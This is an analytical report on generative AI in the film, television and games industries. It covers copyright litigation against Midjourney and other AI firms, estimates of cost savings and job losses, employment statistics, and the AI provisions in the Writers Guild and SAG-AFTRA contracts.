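The main dispute is over what counts as market harm. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief that companies already buy and sell licences for AI training, so a developer who doesn't pay deprives owners of real income. Both California judges had rejected this kind of loss, reasoning that an owner could claim a lost fee for any unlicensed use, which assumes the owner was entitled to one. The Alliance's argument should become stronger as more studios sign training licences, because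 courts can then see what developers pay. However, Fischer reports that the US Justice Department has supported OpenAI's view that licensing would be too cumbersome for training, though not necessarily for what models produce.

### The suit against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Warner Bros. Discovery sued later, and the court combined the cases. The studios claim that Midjourney trained its models on their works and lets customers generate characters such as Yoda and Bugs Bunny.

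The studios' focus on AI-generated pictures of known characters helps their copyright cases. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that this focus may undercut the reasoning in the book cases, which involved models whose output didn't resemble the training material. A picture of Yoda made by a model trained on pictures of Yoda is harder to call transformative.

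Midjourney says its training is fair use and that its customers decide what to create. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it also argues that the studios benefit from similar tools and "cannot have it both ways", and that they never used its procedure for reporting infringing images. To support the first argument, Midjourney demanded details of the studios' own use of AI. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to provide some data but refused the broader requests, according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises Inc. et al v. Midjourney Inc* (2025). Midjourney then asked the court to review that ruling. Evidence that Disney uses models trained on other people's films would embarrass the company but wouldn't show that Midjourney had permission to use Disney's films.

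Under an order of 29 September, Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. A named person must swear that nothing is missing (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). The files could show whether any of the material came from pirated copies, the issue that made Anthropic's case so expensive.

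The studios also accuse Midjourney of contributory infringement, or helping or encouraging customers to infringe. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability for internet providers, and Midjourney asked the trial court to reject the claim on that basis. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The trial court had not decided by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins this point, it will still face the direct infringement claim, and no court has yet ruled on its fair-use defence.

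Damages may matter less to Midjourney than a court order to change its software. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, however many copies it makes. If the studios proved infringement of 150 films and series, the maximum would be $22.5 million. An order to block the characters or retrain the models could cost Midjourney much more, particularly if other copyright owners then demanded the same.

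### Chinese video models

The same three studios have sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax asked the court to dismiss the case on three grounds, and on 22 May 2026 a federal judge in California rejected all of them. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains the reasoning:

- MiniMax said American courts had no power over it. The judge found enough of a connection in its application for a US trademark.
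- MiniMax said the studios hadn't shown that they owned copyright in the characters separately from the films. The judge replied that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character, and that the complaint listed dozens of them.
- MiniMax called the infringement claims inadequate. The judge pointed to sample images made by the studios' lawyers, which showed near-perfect likenesses, and to advertisements in which MiniMax had used the characters itself.

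This ruling only lets the case continue, since at this stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. But the judge accepted the contributory claim because of the advertisements, even though the Supreme Court had issued its decision on internet providers two months earlier. The ruling helps the studios against Midjourney only if they can show Midjourney promoted itself in a similar way.

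ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has so far settled its dispute with Hollywood studios by negotiation. After it released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, five large studios demanded that it stop infringing their copyrights. The Motion Picture Association, their trade group, then sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In August the association and ByteDance signed an agreement on safeguards (Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026)). ByteDance had reportedly already added the protections to Seedance 2.5, released in July (PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026)).

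The safeguards seem to have helped without solving the problem. The startup VN.ai tested 15 models, and all of them produced protected characters at least once even when the prompt didn't name one. Seedance 2.5 did noticeably better after the studios' demands, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* ("Midjourney tops the ranking of AI models that infringe Hollywood studios' copyrights"). VN.ai's business is checking models for infringement, so it gains from finding some. Still, a model that draws famous characters without being asked is a hazard for film-makers, who could put one in the background of a shot without noticing.

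### Licensed models and studio deals

A production can avoid much of this risk by using a model trained only on licensed material. Moonvalley, an American company, says its video model meets this standard. A cheaper option is to train an existing model further on one studio's films, so that it learns their characters and style. This doesn't remove the legal risk from the original model, which may have been trained on unlicensed material. Neither method makes a person the author of the output, so a studio with a fully licensed model would still need the records in the table.

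Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, tried the second option. In 2024 it agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its library of more than 20,000 titles. A year later TheWrap reported that the project was struggling, partly because even that library was too small. Lionsgate nevertheless bought a stake in Runway in early June 2026. The two companies now plan to develop creative projects together, according to eNCA.

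The stake gives Lionsgate some exposure to Runway's lawsuits. A federal judge in New York has refused to dismiss a proposed class action accusing Runway of scraping YouTube videos to train its models (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). Visual artists are also suing Runway, Midjourney and Stability AI in an older case. The judge in that case has postponed the summary judgment hearing, which could decide it without a trial, to September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). A film that starts production with Runway's tools today could be in cinemas before the law is settled.

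Days after the Lionsgate deal, Google invested in A24, the independent studio that made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The money went from an AI developer to a studio, the reverse of Lionsgate's deal. eNCA mentions no licence to train on A24's films, so the investment shouldn't be counted as a licensing deal.

Studios can also license their characters for use in AI-generated content. In December 2025, while it was suing Midjourney, Disney agreed to let users of OpenAI's Sora generate videos with more than 200 of its characters. OpenAI announced Sora's closure three months later. The agreement suggests that Disney objects less to generated images of its characters than to losing control of them and missing out on licensing fees. Writers' and performers' unions are bargaining over what their members receive when a studio licenses their work for training.

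### What viewers say and what they watch

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how important it was to be able to tell whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or from people. Seventy-six percent answered "extremely" or "very" important, while 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could tell. The question covers fake news as well as films, however, and someone who worries about forged speeches may not mind AI-generated scenery in a film. People can accept a particular use of AI even if they dislike AI in general, as the survey described by Duke University found for dubbing.

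People rate work lower when they are told AI made it, at least for pictures and short stories. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-made pictures with randomly assigned labels. Participants rated the same pictures higher when the label named a human artist. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave more than 650 Americans the first half of a story by ChatGPT and told only half of them that AI had written it. Those who knew rated it lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the ending as those who believed a human had written it.

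These experiments partly support an argument by the director Steven Soderbergh, who used about ten minutes of generated images in a documentary about John Lennon. According to Фильм Про, he argues that people would have reacted differently if the same footage had been made with conventional effects, taken two years and cost $2.5 million. However, reactions to a story that takes minutes to read are an imperfect guide to reactions to films, because people usually choose a film for its cast, its subject or a friend's recommendation.

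Box-office results are more relevant to studios but harder to interpret. The horror film *Late Night with the Devil* (2024) contained three AI-generated still images. News of the images led to calls for a boycott just before the film's American release, but it still had the best opening weekend in its distributor's history, at $2.8 million. Adrien Brody won the Oscar for best actor for *The Brutalist* despite the dispute over its AI-altered Hungarian dialogue. Both films used very little AI. *Young Washington* used more and still found an audience, while *Sanxingdui*, which had AI-generated people throughout, flopped.

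The pattern might mean that viewers tolerate AI up to a limit, or only that generated acting isn't yet good enough. *The Reunion Journey*, the AI film about pandas, earned more, which points to the second explanation. Sales of games that disclose their use of AI are equally hard to interpret.

Viewers sometimes suspect AI use that a studio has not disclosed. Some early viewers of David Fincher's Netflix film *Cliff Booth* thought they had spotted generative AI. Fincher said AI had been used to match dialogue from different takes to the actors' lips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. A studio that does not disclose a small correction may therefore face suspicion about the whole film.

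Awards and festivals can matter more than ticket buyers for a serious drama that depends on prestige. Фильм Про reports that in 2026 the Academy excluded synthetic performers and AI-written scripts from its awards, and that the Urbanworld festival lost the Writers Guild's long-standing sponsorship after accepting films made with AI. But TechRadar reports that *The Gifted*, an AI-generated trailer, won a science-fiction competition that puts $2.5 million towards turning it into a feature.

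## How much spending and how many jobs automation could reach

A lawsuit or a wary audience can stop a studio from using an AI tool that works, so an estimate of what AI could save has to account for both what it can do and how often companies will use it. Published estimates often combine the two into one percentage, which makes them hard to compare.

### A formula for the saving

One way to estimate the saving is to treat each stage of production separately and add up the results:

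net saving = total budget × sum over stages of (share of budget × reachable share × cost reduction × adoption) − tools − corrections

The reachable share is the part of a stage's spending that goes to tasks a model could help with. The cost reduction is how much using the model lowers the cost of such a task. Adoption is the share of those tasks, weighted by cost, for which the production actually uses the model. Tools include subscriptions and computing, and corrections are the hours people spend fixing the models' output.

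The table applies the formula to a hypothetical $100 million adventure film, which spends less on filming and more on effects than an ordinary drama. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Stage | Budget, $ million | Reachable share | Cost reduction | Adoption | Saving, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, producers, director and leading actors | 20 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Planning and design | 8 | 50% | 30% | 70% | 0.84 |
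| Sets and filming | 45 | 15% | 30% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Visual effects | 15 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 2.70 |
| Editing, sound, colour and dubbing | 7 | 40% | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Insurance and other costs | 5 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Total | 100 | | | | 5.00 |

If tools cost $0.5 million and corrections $1 million, the film costs $3.5 million less. That is 3.5 percent of the budget, although models could help with $24 million of the work.

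Within a stage, doubling any one of the three percentages doubles the saving. The total saving can therefore grow most where a percentage is low and the stage is expensive. Raising only the reachable share of filming to 100 percent adds $4.6 million. Raising only the cost reduction in effects to 100 percent adds $2.7 million, and no other single change adds as much as $2 million. Forecasts of very large savings therefore depend on models replacing the work of crews on set, where models currently do least.

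Corrections would also cancel the whole saving if they cost $4.5 million. Some estimates count them twice. If an effects supervisor says that AI halves the cost of a shot, retouching included, that reduction already accounts for the retouching, so its cost shouldn't be subtracted from the saving again.

Surveys tend to overstate adoption because they count companies rather than how much of their work uses AI. CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), a study of entertainment jobs, classed 69 percent of film, television and animation companies as early adopters of generative AI in late 2023, including some that were still planning their first project. A studio that has tried one tool on one film counts as a full adopter in such a survey, but its adoption in the formula might be 1 percent. The consultancy Deloitte expected the biggest studios to remain cautious in 2025, despite cost pressure.

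### What McKinsey's $10 billion covers

McKinsey estimates that $10 billion of US spending on original content in 2030 will be addressable, meaning it will go on tasks AI could affect in some way. According to the Polish media site Reporterzy.info, McKinsey forecasts $48 billion of original content spending that year, down from $66 billion in 2022. The addressable part is therefore about 21 percent, which McKinsey rounds to 20.

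The estimate leaves out sport, licensed shows, games and every other country. It also treats spending as addressable even if AI would save only a small part of it. For example, if AI lets a compositor finish a $1,000 shot 5 percent faster, the whole $1,000 is addressable, but the saving is at most $50.

It is less clear whether the $10 billion already allows for adoption. McKinsey also describes AI as influencing about 20 percent of original spend within five years, which sounds like a forecast of use and not only of technical reach. If the $10 billion leaves out adoption, the savings would be lower, because the figure would have to be reduced to reflect actual use. The invented film doesn't show which reading is right. Models could reach 24 percent of its budget, and its makers use them on 13 percent, so 20 percent would be plausible under either reading.

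Twenty percent of spending is a fairly cautious estimate. McKinsey wrote in late 2025 that pre- and post-production take half of spending. If that is right, and models could automate none of the filming, the estimate assumes they could automate only two-fifths of pre- and post-production spending.

Estimating savings from addressable spend requires an assumption about how much costs would fall, and McKinsey's two reports give very different figures. Executives saw potential for productivity gains of 5 to 10 percent in specific uses. Studio executives also expected gains of as much as 80 to 90 percent in visual effects and 3D assets.

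| Rate | Applied to $10 billion | Share of $48 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10%, seen in specific uses | $0.5–1 billion | 1–2% |
| 80–90%, expected in effects and 3D assets | $8–9 billion | 17–19% |

Both dollar ranges come from simple multiplication rather than from figures McKinsey published, and neither rate suits the whole $10 billion. In *TrendMacro conversation with McKinsey partner Jamie Vickers*, Luskin (2026) places the gains of 5 to 10 percent in development and pre-production, which are a small part of most live-action budgets. The higher rate is an expectation about the tasks that suit AI best. If effects and 3D assets made up $3 billion of the addressable spend and saved 80 percent, while the other $7 billion saved 10 percent, the total would be $3.1 billion, or about 6 percent of original spend. The $3 billion is a guess, but a result between the two extremes is more likely than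 either extreme.

The word "efficiency" causes a further problem. An 80 percent efficiency gain could mean that a task takes 80 percent less time, or that an artist produces 80 percent more in an hour. In the second case,

time saved = gain ÷ (1 + gain)

so a gain of 80 percent saves only 44 percent of the time, and a gain of 90 percent saves 47 percent. On that reading the upper range falls from $8–9 billion to about $4.5 billion. For small gains the distinction hardly matters, since 10 percent more output per hour saves 9 percent of the time.

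None of these figures is net of the cost of the tools. GlobalData's *Artificial Intelligence in Film and TV* forecasts that media companies' spending on AI will grow from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $12.5 billion in 2029. The 2029 figure is more than all the spending McKinsey considers addressable in American productions, but it includes AI that media companies buy for advertising and other work outside production. Luskin describes AI tools as cheap compared with earlier technologies such as computer-generated imagery, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. For a single film, corrections will probably cost more than software.

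### A bank's larger estimates

Morgan Stanley's *How AI Benefits—and Threatens—the Entertainment Industry* (2025) estimates that generative AI could cut programming costs by about 10 percent at major media companies, and costs at film and television producers by as much as 30 percent. The 30 percent could refer to either content costs or total expenses. Content makes up about half of these producers' total expenses, so a 30 percent cut in content costs would reduce total expenses by about 15 percent. Cutting total expenses by 30 percent through content savings alone would require content costs to fall by about 60 percent.

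Even the milder reading conflicts with McKinsey's estimate, because 30 percent of $48 billion is $14.4 billion, which is more than the entire $10 billion of addressable spend. The bank's analyst Benjamin Swinburne expects digital or virtual components to replace physical production, so he evidently assumes AI will reach much more of the filming than McKinsey does.

In the invented film, planning, effects and the rest of post-production together cost $30 million, so the assumed 30 percent saving would require all three to be free if the shoot were unchanged. If models could instead do half of the filming at half the cost, and were used wherever possible, the film would save about 15 percent before paying for tools and corrections. A 30 percent saving is easier to imagine in animation, which has no shoot, and Morgan Stanley sees more opportunity there.

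For games, Morgan Stanley's *The $22 Billion Profit Opportunity in AI + Gaming* (2026) estimates that lower costs and shorter schedules could add $22 billion to companies' profits. The Star's *Gaming industry could unlock $22 billion in profits on AI-driven cost cuts* (2026) reports that the bank expects players to spend $275 billion in 2026 and companies to put about 20 percent of it, or $55 billion, into developing and operating games. If the whole $22 billion came out of those costs, they would have to fall by 40 percent.

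That would be a very large cut for an industry in which only 36 percent of GDC survey respondents used generative AI at work, mostly for research, email and code. The base may also be too high. Newzoo expects players to spend $213.9 billion in 2026. Twenty percent of that is $43 billion, and the same saving would require cutting this smaller base by about half.

Shorter schedules are the more believable part of the estimate, because a game's cost depends largely on how many people work on it and for how long. At $10,000 per person per month, a studio saves $12 million if a team of 200 finishes six months early and the studio either has other work for them or lets them go.

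In 2023 Bain found that only 20 percent of games executives thought generative AI would reduce costs, while most expected better quality and faster releases. BCG now estimates that about half of studios use AI, but warns that finding customers may become harder if quickly made games saturate the market. The $22 billion depends on publishers keeping their savings as profit instead of using them to compete through lower prices, larger games or more advertising, and Morgan Stanley expects AI to increase competition.

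### Why cheaper work may not shrink budgets

What a studio spends on effects is the price of a shot times the number of shots. If AI lowers the price by a fraction *p*, spending stays the same when the number of shots grows by

p ÷ (1 − p)

If the price of a shot falls by 10 percent, a director needs only 11 percent more shots to use up the saving, which few directors would find difficult. A 50 percent cut requires twice as many shots, and an 80 percent cut requires five times as many. A two-hour film has room for only so many shots, so very large price cuts are harder to absorb within one production. The studio could still ask for more revisions of each shot or make more films.

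Computer-generated imagery is the usual precedent for generative AI's effect on film budgets. McKinsey's *Oscars at 98* links the 30 percent rise in blockbuster budgets over two decades to audiences' higher expectations. But US consumer prices rose by about 60 percent between 2005 and 2025, so if McKinsey didn't adjust for inflation, real budgets fell. Stars' fees and foreign markets also influence what a studio will spend on a blockbuster. The history therefore shows only that computer-generated imagery failed to make big films cheap, not that it made them expensive.

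AI may also follow a different course because the tools cost much less. Few companies could afford the computers and staff behind the first digital dinosaurs, so a studio that paid for them had something its rivals lacked. If any small producer can generate a convincing dinosaur, a major studio gains less by adding more of them and may prefer to spend the money on a famous actor.

Netflix plans to spend its savings on more programmes. Its content spending rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025, Gerut reports, and is expected to grow 10 percent this year, compared with an average of 8 percent over the past five years. This growth is consistent with the plan but doesn't confirm it. Netflix expects live programming to take 5 percent of content spending, or about $0.9 billion. If most of that is new spending, it could account for as much as half of this year's increase.

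Even if the savings from generative AI stay in the industry, they may not go to the people whose work became cheaper. Morgan Stanley expects media companies to spend much of the savings on marketing, leading talent and sports rights. If a studio saves $5 million on compositing and pays it to a star, its total budget stays the same but it employs fewer compositors.

The opposing view is that audiences have little time to watch more. American adults already watch video for nearly seven hours a day, and McKinsey expects total viewing time to level off. If every service made twice as many series for the same number of viewing hours, each series would get half the viewing on average. The services' combined revenue would hardly change, so they would have little reason to keep making the extra series. McKinsey also forecasts a decline in American spending on original programming, which suggests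 that buyers already behave this way.

Even if total viewing stays flat, Netflix can spend its savings from automation on better shows to win viewers from Disney, and Disney can respond in the same way. This competition could keep budgets up for years, but it weakens when companies merge and have fewer rivals to outspend, or when investors demand profits. Budgets are therefore most likely to shrink for routine programmes that compete mainly on price, and least likely to shrink for the large productions that persuade people to subscribe.

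### Forecasting jobs from a survey

CVL Economics, a consulting firm, forecast in January 2024 that generative AI would affect about 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4 percent of the 555,000 it counted. The four groups that commissioned the study, including the Animation Guild (a union) and the Concept Art Association, had an interest in showing that artists needed protection. But the survey respondents were managers, and some may have wanted their companies to look advanced.

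CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries between 17 November and 22 December 2023. Its film and television results draw on 150 of them, including 30 from radio and television broadcasting. Respondents estimated what share of jobs AI would consolidate or replace over the next three years, and named the roles most at risk. CVL turned the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry and combined these scores with official employment figures, descriptions of each occupation and data from job advertisements.

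The study counted a job as affected, or "disrupted" in its usual wording, if AI would change enough of its tasks for an employer to merge it with another job, replace it with a different role or eliminate it. The total for all entertainment was about 204,000 jobs. The study says these jobs would not necessarily all be lost, but it also calls them "displaced". A storyboard artist who takes over a departing colleague's design work might count as affected and still be employed.

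CVL's estimate is too low in one respect because it leaves out freelancers, who do much of the work in film and may be the first to lose it, since a producer can simply stop hiring them. It also leaves out any new jobs that AI might create, which makes it too high as a measure of net job losses, and 94 percent of the managers expected new roles or job titles.

The survey's weakest point is that the managers could have known so little. Three-quarters said AI had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division, when video models could produce only a few seconds of rough footage. The programs that film and television companies named most often included DeepDream, a 2015 Google project known for adding dogs' faces to photographs, which suggests that some managers were choosing familiar names from a list.

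Their ranking of the jobs at risk also looks doubtful now. About a third expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, but only 15 percent expected it to displace storyboard artists, illustrators and animators. Image models have since proved much better at drawing storyboards than 3D generators are at building characters animators can use.

CVL's warning about junior staff has held up better. CVL expected the most exposed jobs to be entry-level ones, where people also learn the trade and meet future employers. A studio that stops hiring junior compositors saves money immediately, but in ten years it may struggle to find supervisors who can see what is wrong with a generated shot.

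### Film employment since the forecast

Nobody counts jobs "affected" by AI, so we can't check the forecast directly, but employment figures can show how many jobs disappeared. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), film and video production, excluding cinemas, had 227,800 payroll jobs in December 2023, when CVL finished its survey, and 185,200 in February 2026.

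The loss of 42,600 jobs is a fall of 19 percent, which is similar to CVL's 21.4 percent only by coincidence, because CVL started from a much larger number of jobs. Even if AI caused every loss, the total is just over a third of the 118,500 that CVL forecast. The bureau's account of the past few years suggests that AI caused few of the losses.

| Period | Production jobs at start | At end | Change | Main events |
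|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | 289,100 | 233,400 | −55,700 | ChatGPT appears in late November |
| January to April 2023 | 233,400 | 251,800 | +18,400 | |
| April to October 2023 | 251,800 | 204,100 | −47,700 | Writers' and actors' strikes |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | 204,100 | 232,800 | +28,700 | Strikes end |
| February to November 2024 | 232,800 | 196,800 | −36,000 | |
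| November 2024 to February 2026 | 196,800 | 185,200 | −11,600 | Video models improve quickly |

The largest fall in jobs came before the strikes. Almost all of it happened in the two months or so after ChatGPT's release, too soon for film companies to have replaced tens of thousands of workers with a new chatbot. More than half of it came in a single month, so part may reflect how the bureau adjusts its data. The decline then slowed in 2025, just as studios began putting generated images on screen. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have grown as the tools improved.

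A slow effect could still be too small to see in these numbers. Most independent effects and post-production companies are not counted in the production series, although their work is among the most exposed to automation. In October 2025, film distribution, post-production services and sound recording together had only about 36,000 jobs, so even severe losses among effects artists would barely change the national total.

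More recent figures cover a wider group that includes these companies and cinemas. This group had 337,400 jobs in March 2026, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March*, and 328,400 in October, according to a preliminary figure in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. The October figure was 19,600, or 5.6 percent, lower than a year earlier. The whole information sector, which also includes publishing, shrank slightly less, by 4.2 percent, according to the Bureau, while total American payrolls grew by 885,000 (the Bureau's *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*).

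Comparing these numbers with older ones can mislead, because the bureau's figure for a given month can change after it is first published. In December 2025, FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, a page in a Federal Reserve database, showed 390,000 jobs for October 2025. The bureau's later data imply 348,000 for the same month. Comparing the older figure with the one for October 2026 would show a loss of 61,600 jobs instead of 19,600.

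The unemployment rate among film and sound workers is even less reliable. It rose from 7.9 percent in July 2026 to 19.3 percent in October, but it comes from a survey of about 60,000 of the country's roughly 130 million households. A sample that size would include only about 150 people on film and sound payrolls, so fewer than 20 of them losing work could produce the whole increase.

FRED's *Employment for Information*, an index that includes the self-employed, fell by 11 percent between 2022 and 2024, so the missing payroll workers did not simply become freelancers.

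### Commissions, locations and strikes

Fewer commissions can explain much of the decline in production employment since 2022. If original spend falls by 2 percent a year from 2025 to reach $48 billion in 2030, it was about $53 billion in 2025, a fifth less than the $66 billion of 2022. Average production employment fell by 31 percent over the same three years. If pay rises made an hour of work 12 percent more expensive in 2025 than in 2022 (an assumption), the smaller budget would have bought about 28 percent less labour, which is close to the fall in employment. The comparison is rough because crews also make advertisements and corporate videos, but it leaves little of the decline to attribute to AI.

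The 2023 strikes show clearly in the data because the bureau counts people on a payroll, and strikers drop out of the count. Production employment recovered only partly after the strikes ended. In February 2024 it was still 19,000 below its April 2023 level, and it soon began to fall again. The bureau names the strikes as a contributor to the downward trend that has lasted into 2026. A strike can have such a lasting effect if studios use the pause to cancel projects, but they may have intended to cancel them anyway.

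Production has also moved to places with lower wages or larger subsidies, such as Britain. *WGA Endorses Nithya Raman in Los Angeles Mayor Race* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the Writers Guild said in its endorsement that production was "leaving Hollywood". This is a serious loss for Los Angeles, but the national job count falls only when a series moves abroad, for example to London. A move to Atlanta shifts the work from crews in California to crews in Georgia.

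Automation should raise output per hour, but productivity statistics cannot distinguish an increase caused by AI from one with other causes. In film and sound recording, output per hour rose by 21 percent in 2023, when companies continued to sell finished films while strikes kept many of the people who make them off work. It rose by another 6.7 percent in 2024, when the industry cut hours faster than output fell.

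No study appears to have isolated AI's effect on film or games employment. In *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs*, Cloud Y (2026) argues from payroll data that ChatGPT doesn't explain the job losses in the information sector as a whole. The timing of job losses is useful evidence against the claim that AI simply replaced workers, but it can't show what employment would have been without AI. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI on similar productions. For example, strikes and fewer commissions reduce work for both compositors and camera operators, whereas AI should reduce it mainly for compositors.

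McKinsey's percentages give a rough idea of how many jobs AI could affect. If jobs are spread across tasks in the same way as spending, AI could affect 20 percent of the 185,200 production jobs, or about 37,000. If studios also order no extra work, gains of 5 to 10 percent would remove 1,900 to 3,700 of those jobs, and gains of 80 to 90 percent would remove 30,000 to 33,000. These are rough calculations, not forecasts. Even the highest figure is less than a third of the 104,000 production jobs that disappeared between October 2022 and February 2026.

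### Layoffs in games

CVL's forecast for games was lower than for film, at 52,400 affected jobs, or 13.4 percent, although games companies used AI more. Its base of 390,500 American games jobs seems too large to include only game studios, and only 45 of the 60 managers behind the result worked in games. The other 15 worked in streaming services, social networks and other online media.

Large layoffs were already under way when the study appeared, before coding agents could do much of a programmer's work. Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*, cut 530 jobs in January 2024, about 11 percent of its staff, and said it had lost focus. Unity announced cuts the same month, and Microsoft laid off 1,900 people in its games business a few months after buying Activision Blizzard. Studios had hired heavily during the pandemic, and mergers had left some companies with duplicate departments.

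AI could have a larger effect from now on. At $10,000 per person per month, Morgan Stanley's $22 billion estimate equals the cost of about 183,000 developers for a year. Lower wages in many countries would raise that number, while savings on servers and other non-staff costs would lower it. Publishers could also keep their staff and release more games. But the full $22 billion can become extra profit only if companies stop paying for a great deal of work that people do now.

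The number of people making games may not fall when studios lay off staff. Developers released 40 percent more games on Steam in the first eleven months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and some of those developers may have lost studio jobs. Payroll figures don't include self-employed developers. Most of these games find very few players, so many of their developers probably earn much less than a studio paid them.

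## Writers' and actors' disputes in film and television

Writers and actors began bargaining over AI before they had visibly lost much work to it. Their contracts with the studios run for three or four years, so a union that waits for proof of job losses may have to wait years more to negotiate. In 2023 American writers and actors went on strike partly over tools that studios had hardly begun to use. In 2026 both unions bargained over AI again and settled without a strike.

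### The 2023 strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023, according to LAist, during negotiations with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major US studios and streaming services. A WGA (2023) chart shows each side's position the day before. The union wanted the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, that its output would not count as source material (such as a novel that a script adapts), and that nobody would train AI on members' scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about new technology.

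AI was one of many issues in dispute. The WGA valued all its proposals at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. The two sides were also far apart on streaming payments and on how many writers a series must employ.

The studios said in AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023) that writers themselves wanted to use AI without losing credit, and that the existing contract already limited the word "writer" to a person. This addressed credit but not pay, because a studio could still have generated a poor first draft and hired a writer at the lower rate for a rewrite.

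In August, 113 days into the strike, the studios promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The WGA rejected that offer too. DLA Piper (2023) reported that writers could return to work on 27 September, after 148 days on strike.

SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors, voice actors and other performers, had joined the striking writers on 14 July. The two unions had last been on strike together in 1960. SAG-AFTRA wanted studios to get performers' consent and pay them fairly whenever they made digital replicas of them or used AI to change a performance substantially. In *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors (extras), pay them for half a day and use their likenesses forever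 without consent. The AMPTP called this false and said its proposal limited a replica to the film that had hired the extra and required consent for any other use. The actors' strike ended on 9 November after 118 days, SAG-AFTRA told its members.

### What happens to an AI draft

The writers' contract allows a studio to generate a script with AI but removes much of the financial reason to do so. Under the text published by the WGA (2023), AI is not a writer and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that writers are paid to produce. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft must disclose that AI generated it. The draft does not affect the writer's pay, credit or separated rights, the rights that the author of an original story keeps, such as the right to publish it as a book.

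In one example in the contract, a studio generates a screenplay with AI and tells Writer A to rewrite it. The studio must pay Writer A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts without any assigned material. If Writer B later rewrites Writer A's version, Writer B gets only the minimum for a rewrite, because a person wrote the earlier draft.

A new screenplay can pay much more than a rewrite. According to the WGA's summary, the 2026 contract adds a minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite" of a high-budget film, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. A bad AI draft would likely need that kind of rewrite, but the studio would owe the writer the fee for a new screenplay instead.

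A studio can't require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though it can require them to use a plagiarism checker. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, and the resulting script counts as their own work for pay and credit. The studio can refuse, for instance because generated passages might weaken its copyright.

The WGA had first wanted to keep AI from writing at all, but it accepted a contract under which AI output doesn't count as writing. These rules apply only to AI material that nobody has previously published or exploited. The contract forbids studios from publishing a generated story, for example as a book, in order to avoid the rules, but the union would have to prove that motive.

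The AI rules also do not protect the number of jobs. If AI helped three writers do the work of six, those three would receive full pay and the other three would receive nothing. The WGA also won minimum staffing levels for television series in 2023, which offer more protection against such job losses. Neither measure protects script readers, because they write coverage reports rather than scripts.

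### Consent and pay for a replica

The actors' 2023 contract distinguishes two kinds of digital replica. A producer makes an employment-based replica with the actor's physical participation, usually by scanning, while employing the actor on a film. An independently created replica shows a recognisable actor whom the producer has not hired for that film. Both require the actor's consent to a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023). The actor must sign or initial this consent separately, so a producer can't hide it among the contract's other terms.

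For a replica used in the film that hired the actor, the basic payment is

payment = actor's daily rate × days the actor would have worked in person

Suppose an actor earns $1,300 a day and the producer uses her replica to show her crossing a frozen lake. If filming her there would have taken two days, the producer owes her $2,600 and usually residuals (payments for later showings). The producer avoids the trip to the lake but still pays her wages. The contract requires the producer to estimate the number of days in good faith and by objective criteria.

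The producer owes nothing extra if the actor's existing salary would have covered those days, if she also performed in the scene in person, or if she works under Schedule F, a set of terms for highly paid stars. To use the replica in a different film, the producer normally has to ask for consent again when that film is made and pay at least the minimum daily rate. An actor's consent continues after death unless she limited it. Any consent still needed then must come from her representative, or from the union if nobody can find one.

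Under similar rules, producers must give extras 48 hours' notice of a scan, get their consent and pay them for a full day if they are not otherwise working that day. The rules don't cover "tiling", in which artists copy footage of extras to make a crowd look larger.

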